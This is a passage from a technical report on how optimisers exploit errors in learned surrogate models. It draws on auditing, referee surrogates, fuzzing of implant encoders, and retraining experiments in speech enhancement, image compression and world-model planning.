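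They sorted the 120 accuracies and took the 12th lowest as the floor, so about a tenth of the audited choices fell below it. For future choices, they guaranteed only that at most 20 per cent would fall below the floor, because the audit pools might be unrepresentative. They repeated this for 12 surrogates and tested each on 20,000 new pools. The guarantee held for all 12, with between 3 and 10 per cent of the choices falling below the floor.

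The audit was also compared with a standard statistical method that sets a floor from 120 random candidates. Like the audit's floor, this one was meant to fail at most 20 per cent of the time, and it roughly met that target for random candidates. For top-rated candidates, it failed up to 99 per cent of the time, compared with at most 15 per cent for the audit's floor.

Using the surrogate can quickly save more evaluations than the audit requires. In a related experiment, about one in four of the surrogate's top-rated designs was among the true best 1 per cent, compared with one in a hundred random designs. Finding 100 designs in that best 1 per cent takes about 10,000 evaluations with random search. With the surrogate it takes about 395, plus 200 for training and 120 for the audit, or 715 in total. For fewer than about four designs, random search takes fewer evaluations.

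#### Auditing an encoder

These experiments selected stimuli from random pools, whereas an encoder generates stimuli directly and can produce ones far from the training data. An audit of an encoder should therefore draw random target images instead of pools, run the encoder on each target, and test the resulting stimulus on the true system. The arithmetic is the same, so 299 targets without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such targets fail. An engineer who wants to allow one failure has to decide so in advance and test 473 targets.

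A few hundred runs are easy to do on a simulator but demanding for a patient, whose answers also vary from one trial to the next. Ma and Zhao show that the 120-evaluation audit still works with noisy measurements, but its guarantee is weaker. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the engineer has to lower the floor by about 2.4σ and accept that up to 25 per cent of choices may fall below it.

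An audit no longer applies once the surrogate, the encoder or the source of candidates changes. When Ma and Zhao switched to a different measure of accuracy in the network-design experiments, they repeated the audit with another 120 evaluations, and all 24 new guarantees held. During training, the encoder changes at every step, so a full audit makes sense only at the end. Earlier checks can use fewer targets because they only have to show roughly where the true loss stops falling.

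### A second surrogate as referee

An engineer without access to the true system can fit a second surrogate on separate data and keep it out of the optimisation. If the second surrogate predicts much worse results for the optimised stimuli than the first does, the optimiser may have exploited the first surrogate's errors.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tried this in drug design. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the experiment and re-examine it. Renz and colleagues divided a set of tested molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active against a chosen protein:

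- The optimisation model learned from one half, and the search tried to maximise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that predicted "active". The team ran three search methods on three proteins. The optimisation score kept rising, but the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the optimisation model and its data, and suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

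Langevin and colleagues showed that the classifiers already disagreed before any search. They used all three to score a held-out tenth of the molecules, along with close chemical variants of them. For one protein, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A search would therefore have shown a similar gap even if it had found only ordinary molecules with high optimisation scores. In all three cases, the control scores during the search stayed within the range that this earlier disagreement predicted.

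The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. After the split, a classifier might have had only 20 active molecules to learn from. Langevin and colleagues then built two new tasks on which the classifiers agreed well from the start, and on these tasks the control scores no longer fell behind.

Langevin and colleagues' result does not make the original optimisation scores trustworthy. Picking the molecules with the highest scores is a simple form of search, so the disagreement they found could come from the optimizer's curse acting on ordinary molecules. Either way, the top-rated molecules were probably worse than predicted. The result does change the diagnosis, since better data may help more than a different search method. They also say they have not ruled out exploitation, and the review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* still lists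 it as a risk whenever a search optimises a predicted score.

To detect exploitation, researchers can compare how much a second model disagrees with the first surrogate on optimised stimuli and on ordinary stimuli that the first surrogate rates equally highly. Only extra disagreement on the optimised stimuli suggests exploitation. This comparison is impossible once the optimiser reaches predicted scores that no ordinary stimulus has, which is also where exploitation is most likely.

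#### Why agreement proves little

Agreement between two surrogates is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Split each surrogate's error into a part that both share, *c*, and a part of its own, *u*:

*f̂*₁(*s*) − *f̂*₂(*s*) = (*c* + *u*₁) − (*c* + *u*₂) = *u*₁ − *u*₂

The shared error, *c*, cancels in the difference between the two predictions. If *c* is 0.5 and the separate errors are around 0.02, the predictions differ by only a few hundredths, although both are wrong by about 0.5.

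Similar surrogates may share errors because nobody sampled a certain kind of stimulus, or because both are too simple to fit the true system. Splitting one dataset between them does not help with either problem, as the straight-line example from Bastani and colleagues showed, and it leaves each surrogate with only half the data.

A second surrogate used as a referee is more informative if it rests on different assumptions from the first, for example if it is a physical model and not another neural network. It also has to be kept out of the search. If the engineer adds the referee's score to the loss, the optimiser can exploit errors that the two surrogates share. Repeatedly using the referee to choose between encoders has a similar but milder effect. Methods that train a group of surrogates and penalise stimuli on which they disagree also miss errors that the surrogates share.

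### Distance from the training data

Surrogates tend to be less accurate far from their training data, so an engineer can check for possible exploitation by measuring how far each optimised stimulus lies from the nearest training example. This doesn't require testing the stimuli on the true system.

Ma and Zhao tested how well this distance predicts failure. They fitted 120 surrogates, half linear and half built from decision trees, and called a surrogate bad if it overrated the candidate it chose in more than half of all pools of 1,000. For each surrogate, they measured the average distance from its ten top-rated candidates to the nearest training example. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this distance scored 0.97 at identifying bad linear surrogates and 0.35 at identifying bad tree-based ones.

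Another warning sign is a highest prediction that exceeds every score in the training data. This check gave 0.996 for linear surrogates and 0.37 for trees. A linear surrogate keeps extending its slope beyond the data, so its large errors occur at large distances. The tree-based surrogates overrated candidates that were not unusually far away. Only seven of them were bad and all the tests used one task, so the scores below 0.5 could be chance, but there was no sign that distance helped.

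Distance from the training data can also wrongly flag good stimuli. A search for better stimuli is supposed to find something new, and a surrogate that has learned the right regularity can be accurate well outside its data, so rejecting every distant stimulus would reject some of the best ones.

Distance also becomes insensitive to changes in a few settings when a stimulus has hundreds of them. If a stimulus has 675 settings, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two random stimuli are about 10.6 apart, and this distance varies by about 0.24 from pair to pair. Pushing all three settings of one electrode to an extreme changes the distance by at most about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation.

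Checking each electrode's settings separately avoids part of this problem. For example, it would flag the below-threshold pulses missing from Granley and colleagues' training data. But it would not flag an unusual pattern across many electrodes if each electrode's settings looked normal.

### Checking the stimulus alone

Some faults are visible in the stimulus itself, whatever response it produces. A pulse can be too strong for the tissue, for example, or too long to fit between one pulse and the next. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, searched for such faults in encoders for retinal and cortical implants. They set four limits:

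| Limit | Retinal implant | Cortical implant |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases of a pulse fit into one cycle | 2 × duration ≤ 1 / frequency | Always met |
| Charge per electrode (duration × amplitude) | 0.628 microcoulombs | 20.4 nanocoulombs |
| Total current at any moment | 6 milliamps | 3.6 milliamps |
| Active electrodes | 100 | 30 |

At 200 pulses a second, for instance, a cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so each of a pulse's two phases can last at most 2.5 milliseconds. The cortical encoders use a fixed frequency and duration, so they cannot exceed this limit.

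The search method is coverage-guided fuzzing, which software testers use to find inputs that crash a program. It starts with a few seed images and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a seed image and make ten altered copies, for example by shifting, rotating, blurring or brightening it.
2. Run each copy through the encoder.
3. Record every copy whose stimulus breaks a limit.
4. Add a copy to the seeds if its stimulus does something new.

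Coverage determines which copies count as new. In one of the two best versions, the computer divides each measured quantity by its limit and sorts the results into bins, so a current at 80 per cent of the limit falls into a different bin from one at 120 per cent. A copy becomes a seed if it fills an empty bin. The other version bins the raw amplitudes, frequencies and durations instead. Both stop the search from producing thousands of near-copies of one bad image. The method needs only the encoder's inputs and outputs, so a tester can use it on a commercial device without seeing the network's weights.

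Downing and colleagues tested six retinal and three cortical encoders. The original retinal encoder, trained without any safety terms, violated the pulse-timing and charge limits more than 500,000 times in total. The search deliberately looks for violations, so this count does not measure how often a user would receive an unsafe stimulus.

The other retinal encoders did better, but reducing one kind of violation often increased another. Penalising long pulses reduced charge violations but increased violations of the total-current limit. Penalising both long pulses and high frequencies reduced impossible pulses but increased charge violations. Penalising frequency alone reduced the total number of violations and improved the predicted image quality, lowering the validation loss from 0.0625 to 0.0537. Every cortical encoder produced some violations.

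The journal version of *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with ordinary testing. None of 10,000 test images made the retinal encoder produce an impossible pulse, although fuzzing found such pulses. With no failures in 10,000 images, the failure rate for images of that kind is very likely below 0.03 per cent. Fuzzing can still show that a fault is possible because it also tries altered images that a camera might rarely produce.

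The size of a violation matters as well. The basic cortical encoder could not exceed 21.76 nanocoulombs per electrode, about 7 per cent over the limit, but electrodes that broke the limit were usually at that maximum. Downing and colleagues note that the clinical effects of different degrees of violation are not yet known.

Implants normally have safeguards that clip unsafe stimuli to the permitted range. The electrodes then deliver a different stimulus from the one the encoder chose, and it may produce a much worse image. This happened when Konermann and colleagues converted an older method's negative currents into deliverable ones. The surrogate gap should therefore be measured on the clipped stimulus.

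Violations of these limits are not evidence of exploitation. The retinal encoders in the fuzzing study learned through an explicit phosphene model, not a neural surrogate, and still produced unsafe stimuli because most of their training losses did not penalise such stimuli.

A stimulus can also be safe without producing the intended percept. For example, switching every electrode off satisfies all four limits but shows the user nothing. The stimuli that fooled the surrogate of Granley and colleagues often combined high frequencies with low amplitudes, which keep both charge and total current down, so many of them could pass all four limits. A fuzzer could instead search for target images with a large surrogate gap, but it would then have to evaluate every test on the true system or the reference model.

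## Does training the surrogate on the inputs that fool it stop the exploitation?

Training the surrogate on the optimiser's own outputs stopped the exploitation in an image-compression experiment and gave good results in speech enhancement. In both cases, a reference model scored new outputs throughout training. In robot planning, a similar method clearly helped a gradient-based planner on only one of three tasks. Retraining speech-quality predictors on one kind of attack gave them little protection against other kinds. Granley and colleagues suggested adversarial training for their implant surrogate but did not test it, so the evidence comes from other fields.

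### A frozen surrogate in speech enhancement

A speech enhancer is a network that removes noise from recordings. Engineers often judge enhancers with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a program that compares an enhanced recording with the clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it. Its scores run up to about 4.5. PESQ is not fully differentiable, so one way to optimise an enhancer for it is to train against a surrogate of PESQ. In this setup, PESQ is the reference model and the listeners are the true system.

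Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a surrogate called Quality-Net to predict the PESQ scores of recordings. They then froze it and used it to fine-tune an enhancer already trained to minimise squared error. Three features of the set-up should have limited exploitation. Quality-Net's training data included the output of an enhancer of the same design as well as noisy speech. A constraint on its weights limited how quickly its prediction could change with the input. The enhancer could only multiply each part of the sound's spectrum by a number between 0 and 1, so it could turn sounds down but not add new ones.

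The method worked at first. PESQ rose within a few updates, although further training on squared error had stopped helping. The average score rose from 2.467 to 2.569 on the test recordings and from 2.529 to 2.713 on a second collection. Fifteen listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings and significantly preferred the fine-tuned enhancer.

With more updates, the true PESQ score began to fall while Quality-Net's prediction kept rising. Fu and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's gradients pointed the right way only for the first few iterations. They attributed this to distribution shift, saying that as the enhancer changed, it produced speech unlike anything in Quality-Net's training data.

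### Retraining at every step

Later work by several of the same researchers kept the surrogate up to date. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, adapted the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces data and a second learns to tell its output from real data. In MetricGAN, the second network learns to predict a quality score instead. Each iteration has three steps:

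1. The enhancer processes some noisy recordings.
2. PESQ scores the results, and the surrogate learns to predict those scores.
3. The enhancer adjusts its weights to bring the surrogate's prediction closer to the best possible score.

Let *x* be a noisy recording, *y* the clean original and *g* the enhancer. Let *Q* be the PESQ score, rescaled so that 1 is the best, and *Q̂* the surrogate's prediction of it. The surrogate minimises the average of

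(*Q̂*(*y*, *y*) − 1)² + (*Q̂*(*g*(*x*), *y*) − *Q*(*g*(*x*), *y*))²

and the enhancer minimises the average of

(*Q̂*(*g*(*x*), *y*) − 1)²

The first term of the surrogate's loss trains it to give a clean recording the maximum score. The second trains it to predict the true score, *Q*(*g*(*x*), *y*), of the enhancer's latest output. An ordinary GAN would use 0 as the target for that output, whatever its quality. With the true score as the target, the surrogate only has to be accurate near the enhancer's current output, and its region of accuracy moves as the enhancer changes.

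The enhancer trained this way reached an average PESQ of 2.133, compared with 2.033 for one trained to minimise absolute error. Listeners also significantly preferred MetricGAN's recordings in a test of the same size as before.

Alternately retraining the surrogate and the enhancer led to about the same PESQ score as briefly fine-tuning the enhancer on a frozen surrogate. Both studies tested enhancers of the same design at four shared noise levels, and the unprocessed recordings have identical scores in both, so a rough comparison is possible. Averaged over those levels, the enhancer trained through the frozen Quality-Net scored 2.367 and MetricGAN scored 2.374, each about 0.10 above its own baseline. The advantage of retraining was that the enhancer could learn from the surrogate from the start, without being trained on squared error first.

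### Image compression

An image-compression network turns a picture into a short code and then reconstructs the picture from it. In *ProxIQA*, Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2019) wanted to train such a network using VMAF as the objective. VMAF is a Netflix program that predicts how people would rate picture quality, with scores up to 100. It is not differentiable, so they fitted a small network, ProxIQA, to predict its score from the original and reconstructed pictures.

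Their first attempt used a frozen surrogate. The predicted score quickly approached 100, while the true VMAF scores stayed much lower. For one reconstructed picture, the surrogate predicted 97.74 but the true score was 5.35, a gap of more than 92 points. The researchers point out that the image databases available for training contain distortions such as blur and added noise, which look quite different from those a compression network produces. The network's distortions also change as it trains, so even a database of compressed images would not cover them all.

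Chen and colleagues therefore alternated between the two networks. At each step, the compression network processes a batch of pictures and changes its weights while the surrogate stays fixed. VMAF then scores the reconstructed pictures, and the surrogate changes its weights to match those scores. The compression network minimises

λ[α(*M*ₘₐₓ − *M̂*) + (1 − α)*P*] + *R*

Here *M̂* is the predicted quality, *M*ₘₐₓ the highest possible score, *P* the squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures, and *R* the estimated number of bits in the code. λ sets the balance between quality and file size, and α sets the weight of predicted quality against pixel accuracy. The surrogate is trained to minimise (*M̂* − *M*)², where *M* is the true VMAF score.

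With this change, the true and predicted scores nearly matched from early in training. The pixel term may have contributed to this stability, since it keeps the reconstruction close to the original even when the surrogate is wrong.

The compression also improved. At equal VMAF, the network needed 23.4 per cent fewer bits on a standard set of 24 photographs than the same network trained on pixel error alone, with savings on individual photographs ranging from 16.7 to 33.2 per cent. The average savings on two other image collections were 23.8 and 22.0 per cent. Three other quality metrics improved by smaller amounts, and only the one based directly on pixel error got worse.

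Chen and colleagues also tested how much benefit is lost by training through a surrogate. They used SSIM, an older quality metric that is differentiable, so they could train on it directly as well as through a retrained surrogate. With a pixel term in both cases, direct training saved 22.4 per cent of the bits at equal SSIM, and training through the surrogate kept most of that benefit, saving 19.0 per cent. In the implant study, by contrast, the surrogate-trained encoder's digits were less recognisable than the naive rule's.

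The team also tested the result on people. They compressed ten photographs at four file sizes with each of the two networks, giving eight versions of each photograph. They showed 41 volunteers every pair of versions of the same photograph, 280 pairs in total, and asked which picture they preferred. They used these choices to estimate a quality score for each version. At equal judged quality, the network trained through the surrogate needed 17.7 per cent fewer bits on average, with savings between 9 and 32.3 per cent for individual photographs. The saving for human viewers is clearly real, though somewhat smaller than VMAF indicated.

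### Planning with a world model

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A planner uses it to search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In this report's terms, the world model is the surrogate, the planner is the optimiser, and the action sequence is the stimulus. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of retraining a world model, with a simulator as the reference model.

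The world model works on a compact numerical description of a camera image. Given the description of the present state, *z*, and an action, *a*, the model predicts the next description, *f̂*(*z*, *a*). To plan a sequence of actions, the computer feeds each prediction back into the model with the next action until the sequence ends. It then measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the goal and adjusts the actions to reduce that distance.

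To see how far the model departs from the simulator, the team used the model-simulator gap at each step:

Δ = ‖*f̂*(*z*, *a*) − *z*′‖²

where *z*′ describes the state that the simulator actually produces after action *a*. This is a prediction error, so it differs from the surrogate gap, which compares losses. They averaged it over the actions that the planner chose and compared the result with the average over expert demonstrations, on which the model had trained. A larger error on the planner's actions indicates that planning has taken the model outside the region where it is accurate.

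#### Two planners

Gradient planning starts with random actions and improves them using the model's slopes. The cross-entropy method, a form of sampling-based search, uses only the model's predicted outcomes:

1. Draw many action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the outcome of each with the world model.
3. Keep the sequences that end closest to the goal.
4. Move the distribution to match the ones kept, and repeat.

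Sampling is slow because the model has to predict the outcome of every candidate. Gradient planning needed about a tenth of the time, but it had usually performed worse.

#### Two ways to retrain

The researchers' first method, online world modelling, resembles the alternating retraining used for speech and images. The planner works out a route between the start and end of an expert demonstration. The simulator carries out the planned actions, and the model trains on the states that actually result.

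Their other method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. It alters the expert data slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and trains the model on the altered data. With θ for the model's weights, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ*z*, δ*a* of ‖*f̂*(*z* + δ*z*, *a* + δ*a*) − *z*′‖² ]

No entry of δ*z* may exceed a limit ε*z* in size, and no entry of δ*a* may exceed ε*a*. Finding the exact maximum error would take too long, so the computer approximates it. It starts from a small random change and calculates how the error depends on each entry. It then moves every entry by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that raises the error, and cuts any entry that exceeds its limit back to that limit.

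The target *z*′ stays the same although the action has changed. A slightly different action would usually lead to a slightly different state, so these labels are a little wrong. The method therefore trains the model to treat small changes in its input as having small effects, which makes its slopes less erratic, but it doesn't teach the model what happens after unfamiliar actions.

#### Results

The team tested three tasks with goals 25 steps away. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In PointMaze, a ball has to reach a point in a maze. In Wall, the agent has to pass through a door into another room. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts when the planner could replan along the way. The gradient planner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size.

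| Task | Planner | Original model | Retrained on the planner's actions | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Gradient | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| | Sampling | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Gradient | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| | Sampling | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Wall | Gradient | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| | Sampling | 82 | 90 | 94 |

Retraining the surrogate on the planner's actions raised the success rate of gradient planning by 20 points on PointMaze but did not change it on PushT or Wall. Adversarial training raised it on all three tasks.

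The lack of improvement on PushT is surprising, because retraining did correct the error it targeted. The original model was less accurate on the planner's actions than on expert ones, and the retrained model was not. Parthasarathy and colleagues measured this using plain gradient descent without replanning, and that planner's success rate did not improve either (38 per cent before retraining, 34 per cent after). On PointMaze, where the gradient planner's success rate did rise, the errors were too small to tell whether retraining had closed the gap. A model can therefore be accurate on the actions a planner ends up choosing and still be little help in finding better ones.

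The PushT results suggest that adversarial training helped gradient planning mainly by improving the model's slopes. With the original model, sampling succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts and gradient planning in 76 per cent. The model's predictions were good enough to identify successful plans, but its slopes did not always lead the gradient planner to them. Adversarial training raised gradient planning's success rate to 92 per cent and left sampling's unchanged. The researchers also plotted the planning loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of actions for PushT, and the surface was smoother after adversarial training. The evidence is weaker for Wall, where sampling also did better after adversarial training, so the model's predictions may have improved as well as its slopes.

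#### How firm is the ranking?

All the success rates are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 attempts per figure. On that assumption, the rises from 76 to 92 per cent, from 80 to 94 per cent on Wall and from 68 to 88 per cent on PointMaze are each a little more than twice their standard error. The difference between 88 and 94 per cent on PointMaze could easily be due to chance.

Adversarial training also had the advantage of more data in this comparison. On PushT, it used about 20,000 trajectories, while retraining on the planner's actions used 6,000. On PointMaze, adversarial training used 2,000 and retraining used 500. More simulator runs might have improved the retrained model, but they would have taken time. On Wall, simulating 25 steps took about 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for a prediction from the world model.

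The choice of optimiser matters too. With plain gradient descent in place of Adam, retraining on the planner's actions did better than adversarial training on Wall (38 against 14 per cent) and slightly better on PointMaze (54 against 50 per cent). Retraining also did better with Adam on PointMaze when the goal was 50 steps away (96 against 88 per cent), so neither method is clearly better in general.

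### An audit of speech-quality predictors

The speech experiments described so far used PESQ as the reference model. Many developers now train speech systems on networks that predict listeners' ratings directly. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) measured how easily an optimiser can raise such a network's score without improving the speech, then tested whether retraining prevents this.

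Their audit works as follows:

1. Pass a recording through a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a list of numbers and then restores it. Keep the restored recording for comparison.
2. Train an attacker, a small network that adds an offset to the compressed numbers before the codec restores the sound. The attacker learns by trial and error from the predictor's scores alone, and the overall size of the offset is fixed.
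3. Count a success, or "hack", if the predictor scores the altered recording more than 0.3 points above the restored one, and at least one other measure gets worse by a set margin. The other measures cover intelligibility, distortion, similarity to the original and transcription errors.
4. Repeat with five attackers that differ only in their random starting point, and report the worst case as well as the average.

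The comparison with the restored recording matters because a codec can change the score. For one retrained predictor, the codec added 0.95 points before any attack. Comparing with the original recording made the attack appear to succeed on 31 per cent of recordings, but the corrected figure was 8 per cent. Several attackers are necessary because their training depends heavily on chance. Against one retrained predictor, individual attackers succeeded on between 0 and 38 per cent of recordings.

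The audit found large differences between four widely used predictors on 500 recordings:

| Predictor | Average success rate (%) | Worst of five attackers (%) | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6 | 91.6 | 0.954 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5 | 25.2 | 0.191 |
| DNSMOS | 13.6 | 20.0 | 0.124 |
| UTMOS | 5.7 | 7.6 | 0.144 |

Results varied little among the five attackers, both against NISQA and against UTMOS, so the difference between the two models is not due to chance in training. Developers often use NISQA to train speech systems, so its result is a practical concern.

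#### What retraining achieved

Alavi and Williamson then retrained SSL-MOS on the successful attacks. They had no human ratings for the altered recordings, so they trained the predictor to score each one at least 0.5 points below the unaltered version. They also kept training it on its original human ratings so that it would still predict them accurately. After each round they trained a new attacker, added its successful attacks to the collection, and retrained SSL-MOS.

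For comparison, they trained another version on random changes of the same size, with no attacker and no check that the changes had raised the score. They trained a third version on three kinds of attack at once. The table gives the success rates of new attacks, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the rank correlation between the predictor's scores and human ratings of different speech systems, averaged over 12 data sets unlike the predictor's training data.

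| Version of SSL-MOS | Same codec (%) | Different codec (%) | Gradient attack on the waveform (%) | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 6.5 | 99.9 | 0.731 |
| After round 1 | 5.0 | 16.1 | 100 | 0.690 |
| After round 2 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 100 | 0.682 |
| After round 3 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 100 | 0.637 |
| Three kinds of attack | 8.2 | 1.6 | 84.1 | 0.552 |
| Random changes | 1.9 | 20.0 | 100 | 0.696 |

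Two rounds of retraining made attacks through the same codec much less successful on average, but a third round undid part of the gain. The original predictor's average of 22.6 per cent has a standard deviation of 20.5, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the improvement. Random changes protected as well as the best round of retraining and did not require training attackers.

The protection did not carry over to other attacks. Attacks through a different codec succeeded more often than before, and an attack that used the predictor's gradients to alter the waveform succeeded on nearly every recording. Training on all three kinds of attack helped against the different codec and slightly against the gradient attack, but it reduced the predictor's agreement with listeners the most.

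Agreement held on recordings like those in the original training data, where the correlation went only from 0.922 to 0.920 after three rounds. It fell most on noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suggest that the predictor had learned to give lower scores to any unusual sound, including ordinary noise.

The labels may have caused part of this. The successful attacks lowered two other predictors' scores by only 0.004 and 0.048 points on average, which suggests that they barely affected the sound. Yet SSL-MOS was retrained to lower its score by at least 0.5 points for every such recording. If the other predictors were right, this trained SSL-MOS to penalise tiny changes far too heavily. Exact scores from listeners might have avoided the problem, but collecting them for thousands of altered recordings would be expensive.

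#### Using the retrained predictor

The researchers also trained a small speech enhancer on three versions of SSL-MOS. With the original version, predicted quality rose by 0.263 points and PESQ fell by 0.226. With the version from round 3, predicted quality rose by 0.269 and PESQ fell by only 0.034. With the version trained on random changes, PESQ rose by 0.019. Retraining therefore appears to have made SSL-MOS safer to optimise, although the PESQ results varied widely across the three runs.

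Other measures show that the problem remained. The ratio of speech to distortion fell by about 6 decibels with all three predictors, and intelligibility also declined. The retrained predictor gave a low score (2.77) to the enhancer that had exploited the original predictor, but a high score (3.99) to the enhancer trained with it. That enhancer had started at 3.72, so its score rose even though distortion had increased.

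These results cover one family of predictors and fairly mild attacks. They show how a predictor behaves under this audit, but no listeners took part, so a recording that counts as a hack may sound almost the same to a person.

### What might explain the different results

It matters whether an optimiser uses the surrogate again after the last round of retraining. In image compression, the surrogate is needed only while one compression network trains, so it doesn't matter if it becomes inaccurate again on outputs that the network no longer produces. In planning, every new goal starts a new search on the finished world model, and the audit likewise trained a new attacker against each finished predictor. The surrogate then has to stay accurate on inputs found by searches that its training didn't cover. An implant encoder is more like the compression network, because the surrogate is no longer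 needed once the implant is in use. That is a reason to expect alternating retraining to work better for implants than for planning, provided that a phosphene model can supply the labels.

The experiments also differed in the number and quality of their labels. The image-compression experiment ran for 2.1 million steps of eight pictures each, so VMAF provided about 17 million exact scores. The world models trained on between 500 and 6,000 new trajectories. The retraining in the audit used between 5,800 and 8,900 pairs of recordings, labelled only with which recording should score higher and the minimum difference between their scores.

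Frequent updates seem to help, but they can make training unstable. In *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet*, Xu, Strake and Fingscheidt (2021) had earlier trained an enhancer and a PESQ surrogate, switching between them after small batches of recordings. That version also learned from real recordings without a clean original. It did not improve PESQ on artificial test mixtures, which they attribute to unstable training.

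In the new version, Xu and colleagues held the surrogate fixed for a full pass through the training data, then updated the enhancer's weights once, using the gradients averaged over that pass. The surrogate then trained for a full pass on the updated enhancer's output. Over 25 passes, the enhancer's weights changed only 13 times. PESQ rose from 3.25 to 3.34, while a control run that used squared error instead of the surrogate reached 3.26. When they tried larger steps, training became unstable again and the gain was marginal.

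MetricGAN and the image-compression study updated both networks at every iteration without reporting this problem, so no single schedule suits every task. The surrogate needs to keep pace with the optimiser, and it has more time to do so when the enhancer changes slowly. This may matter more than the number of recordings between updates.

New labels from the true system fill gaps in the surrogate's coverage but may correct erratic slopes only slowly, whereas adversarial training acts on the slopes directly. The frozen compression surrogate clearly lacked coverage, with an error of 92 points on one picture. The planning results on PushT are consistent with erratic slopes. The two faults can also occur together, and neither the speech nor the image experiments measured the surrogate's slope errors.

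The number of settings being optimised does not predict in any simple way whether retraining works. Alternating retraining worked for image patches of 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. PointMaze and Wall each involve only about 50 numbers, for movement in two dimensions over 25 steps, yet retraining helped gradient planning in PointMaze and not in Wall. A large space may still require more labels, and the image experiment had plenty.

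### When the metric itself is wrong

Alternating retraining brings the surrogate closer to whatever supplies the labels. If that is a metric such as PESQ, the optimiser may then exploit the metric's own errors. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PESQetarian* by training an enhancer on a hand-written, differentiable version of PESQ instead of a learned surrogate. This enhancer could produce any sound, whereas those in the Quality-Net and MetricGAN studies could only turn down parts of the recording.

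The enhancer, which the team named the PESQetarian, scored 3.82 on PESQ, high enough to count as state of the art. The unprocessed noisy recordings averaged 1.97, and an enhancer of the same design trained on squared error reached 2.78. The team then asked ten audio experts to rate ten recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. The experts rated the PESQetarian worst, below the noisy recordings it was supposed to improve, and rated the enhancer trained on squared error above both.

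The PESQetarian added high-pitched sounds that PESQ did not penalise properly. Its output scored much worse than the noisy recordings on two other metrics. The score on POLQA, PESQ's official successor, fell from 3.11 to 1.46, and the ratio of speech to distortion fell from 8.4 to −19.8 decibels. A measure of intelligibility improved slightly, so checking only one extra metric might not have revealed the problem.

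To find other weaknesses in PESQ, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a second enhancer to raise both the PESQ score and the distortion. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The researchers then produced the click without a network by replacing only the first sample of every noisy recording with the value 666. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, although this removed none of the noise. That score would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

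The click works because PESQ first adjusts the two recordings to the same loudness. It estimates loudness from the sum of the squared samples, and one enormous sample distorts that sum, making PESQ greatly underestimate the remaining noise. The next stage then removes the click itself by multiplying the first sample by zero. The team made the differentiable version almost immune to the click by estimating loudness from the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead. Its scores still agreed closely with PESQ's on ordinary recordings (a correlation of 0.973). This change does not fix the weakness behind the PESQetarian's high-pitched sounds.

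These weaknesses also help explain why listeners were satisfied with the enhanced speech in the earlier studies but not with the PESQetarian's. Quality-Net and MetricGAN raised PESQ by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points over ordinary training, and their enhancers could not add clicks or high-pitched sounds. The PESQetarian raised it by more than a point with far fewer restrictions. None of the studies varied the restrictions and the amount of optimisation separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

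In a last experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, without an enhancer. Average scores on the differentiable version and PESQ itself agreed to within 0.02 at the start, but after 25,000 steps they were 4.40 on the differentiable version and 3.76 on PESQ. For some recordings, the true PESQ score had begun to fall while the differentiable version's score was still improving. Retraining a surrogate on PESQ scores could narrow this kind of gap. But the POLQA score also fell, from 3.46 to 2.73, and the recordings still contained strong noise and distortion. More PESQ labels would not correct that, because PESQ itself rates these recordings too highly.

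## Can the optimiser be kept where the surrogate is accurate?

Several methods can keep an optimiser away from many of a surrogate's errors without any new data from the true system. On two robot-design benchmarks, plain gradient search produced robots worse than the best one in the training data, while some of these methods produced better ones. But they all depend on assumptions about where the surrogate is wrong, and a search that stays close to the training data can miss the best stimuli.

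Here *f*(*s*) is again a score, where higher is better, and *f̂*(*s*) is the surrogate's prediction of it.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Suppose an engineer has a measure *u*(*s*) of how uncertain the surrogate is about each stimulus. The optimiser can then maximise

*f̂*(*s*) − λ*u*(*s*)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ*u*(*s*) is at least as large as the surrogate's error at every stimulus, this comes with a guarantee. Let *c* be the stimulus with the highest penalised score and *s* any other stimulus. Then

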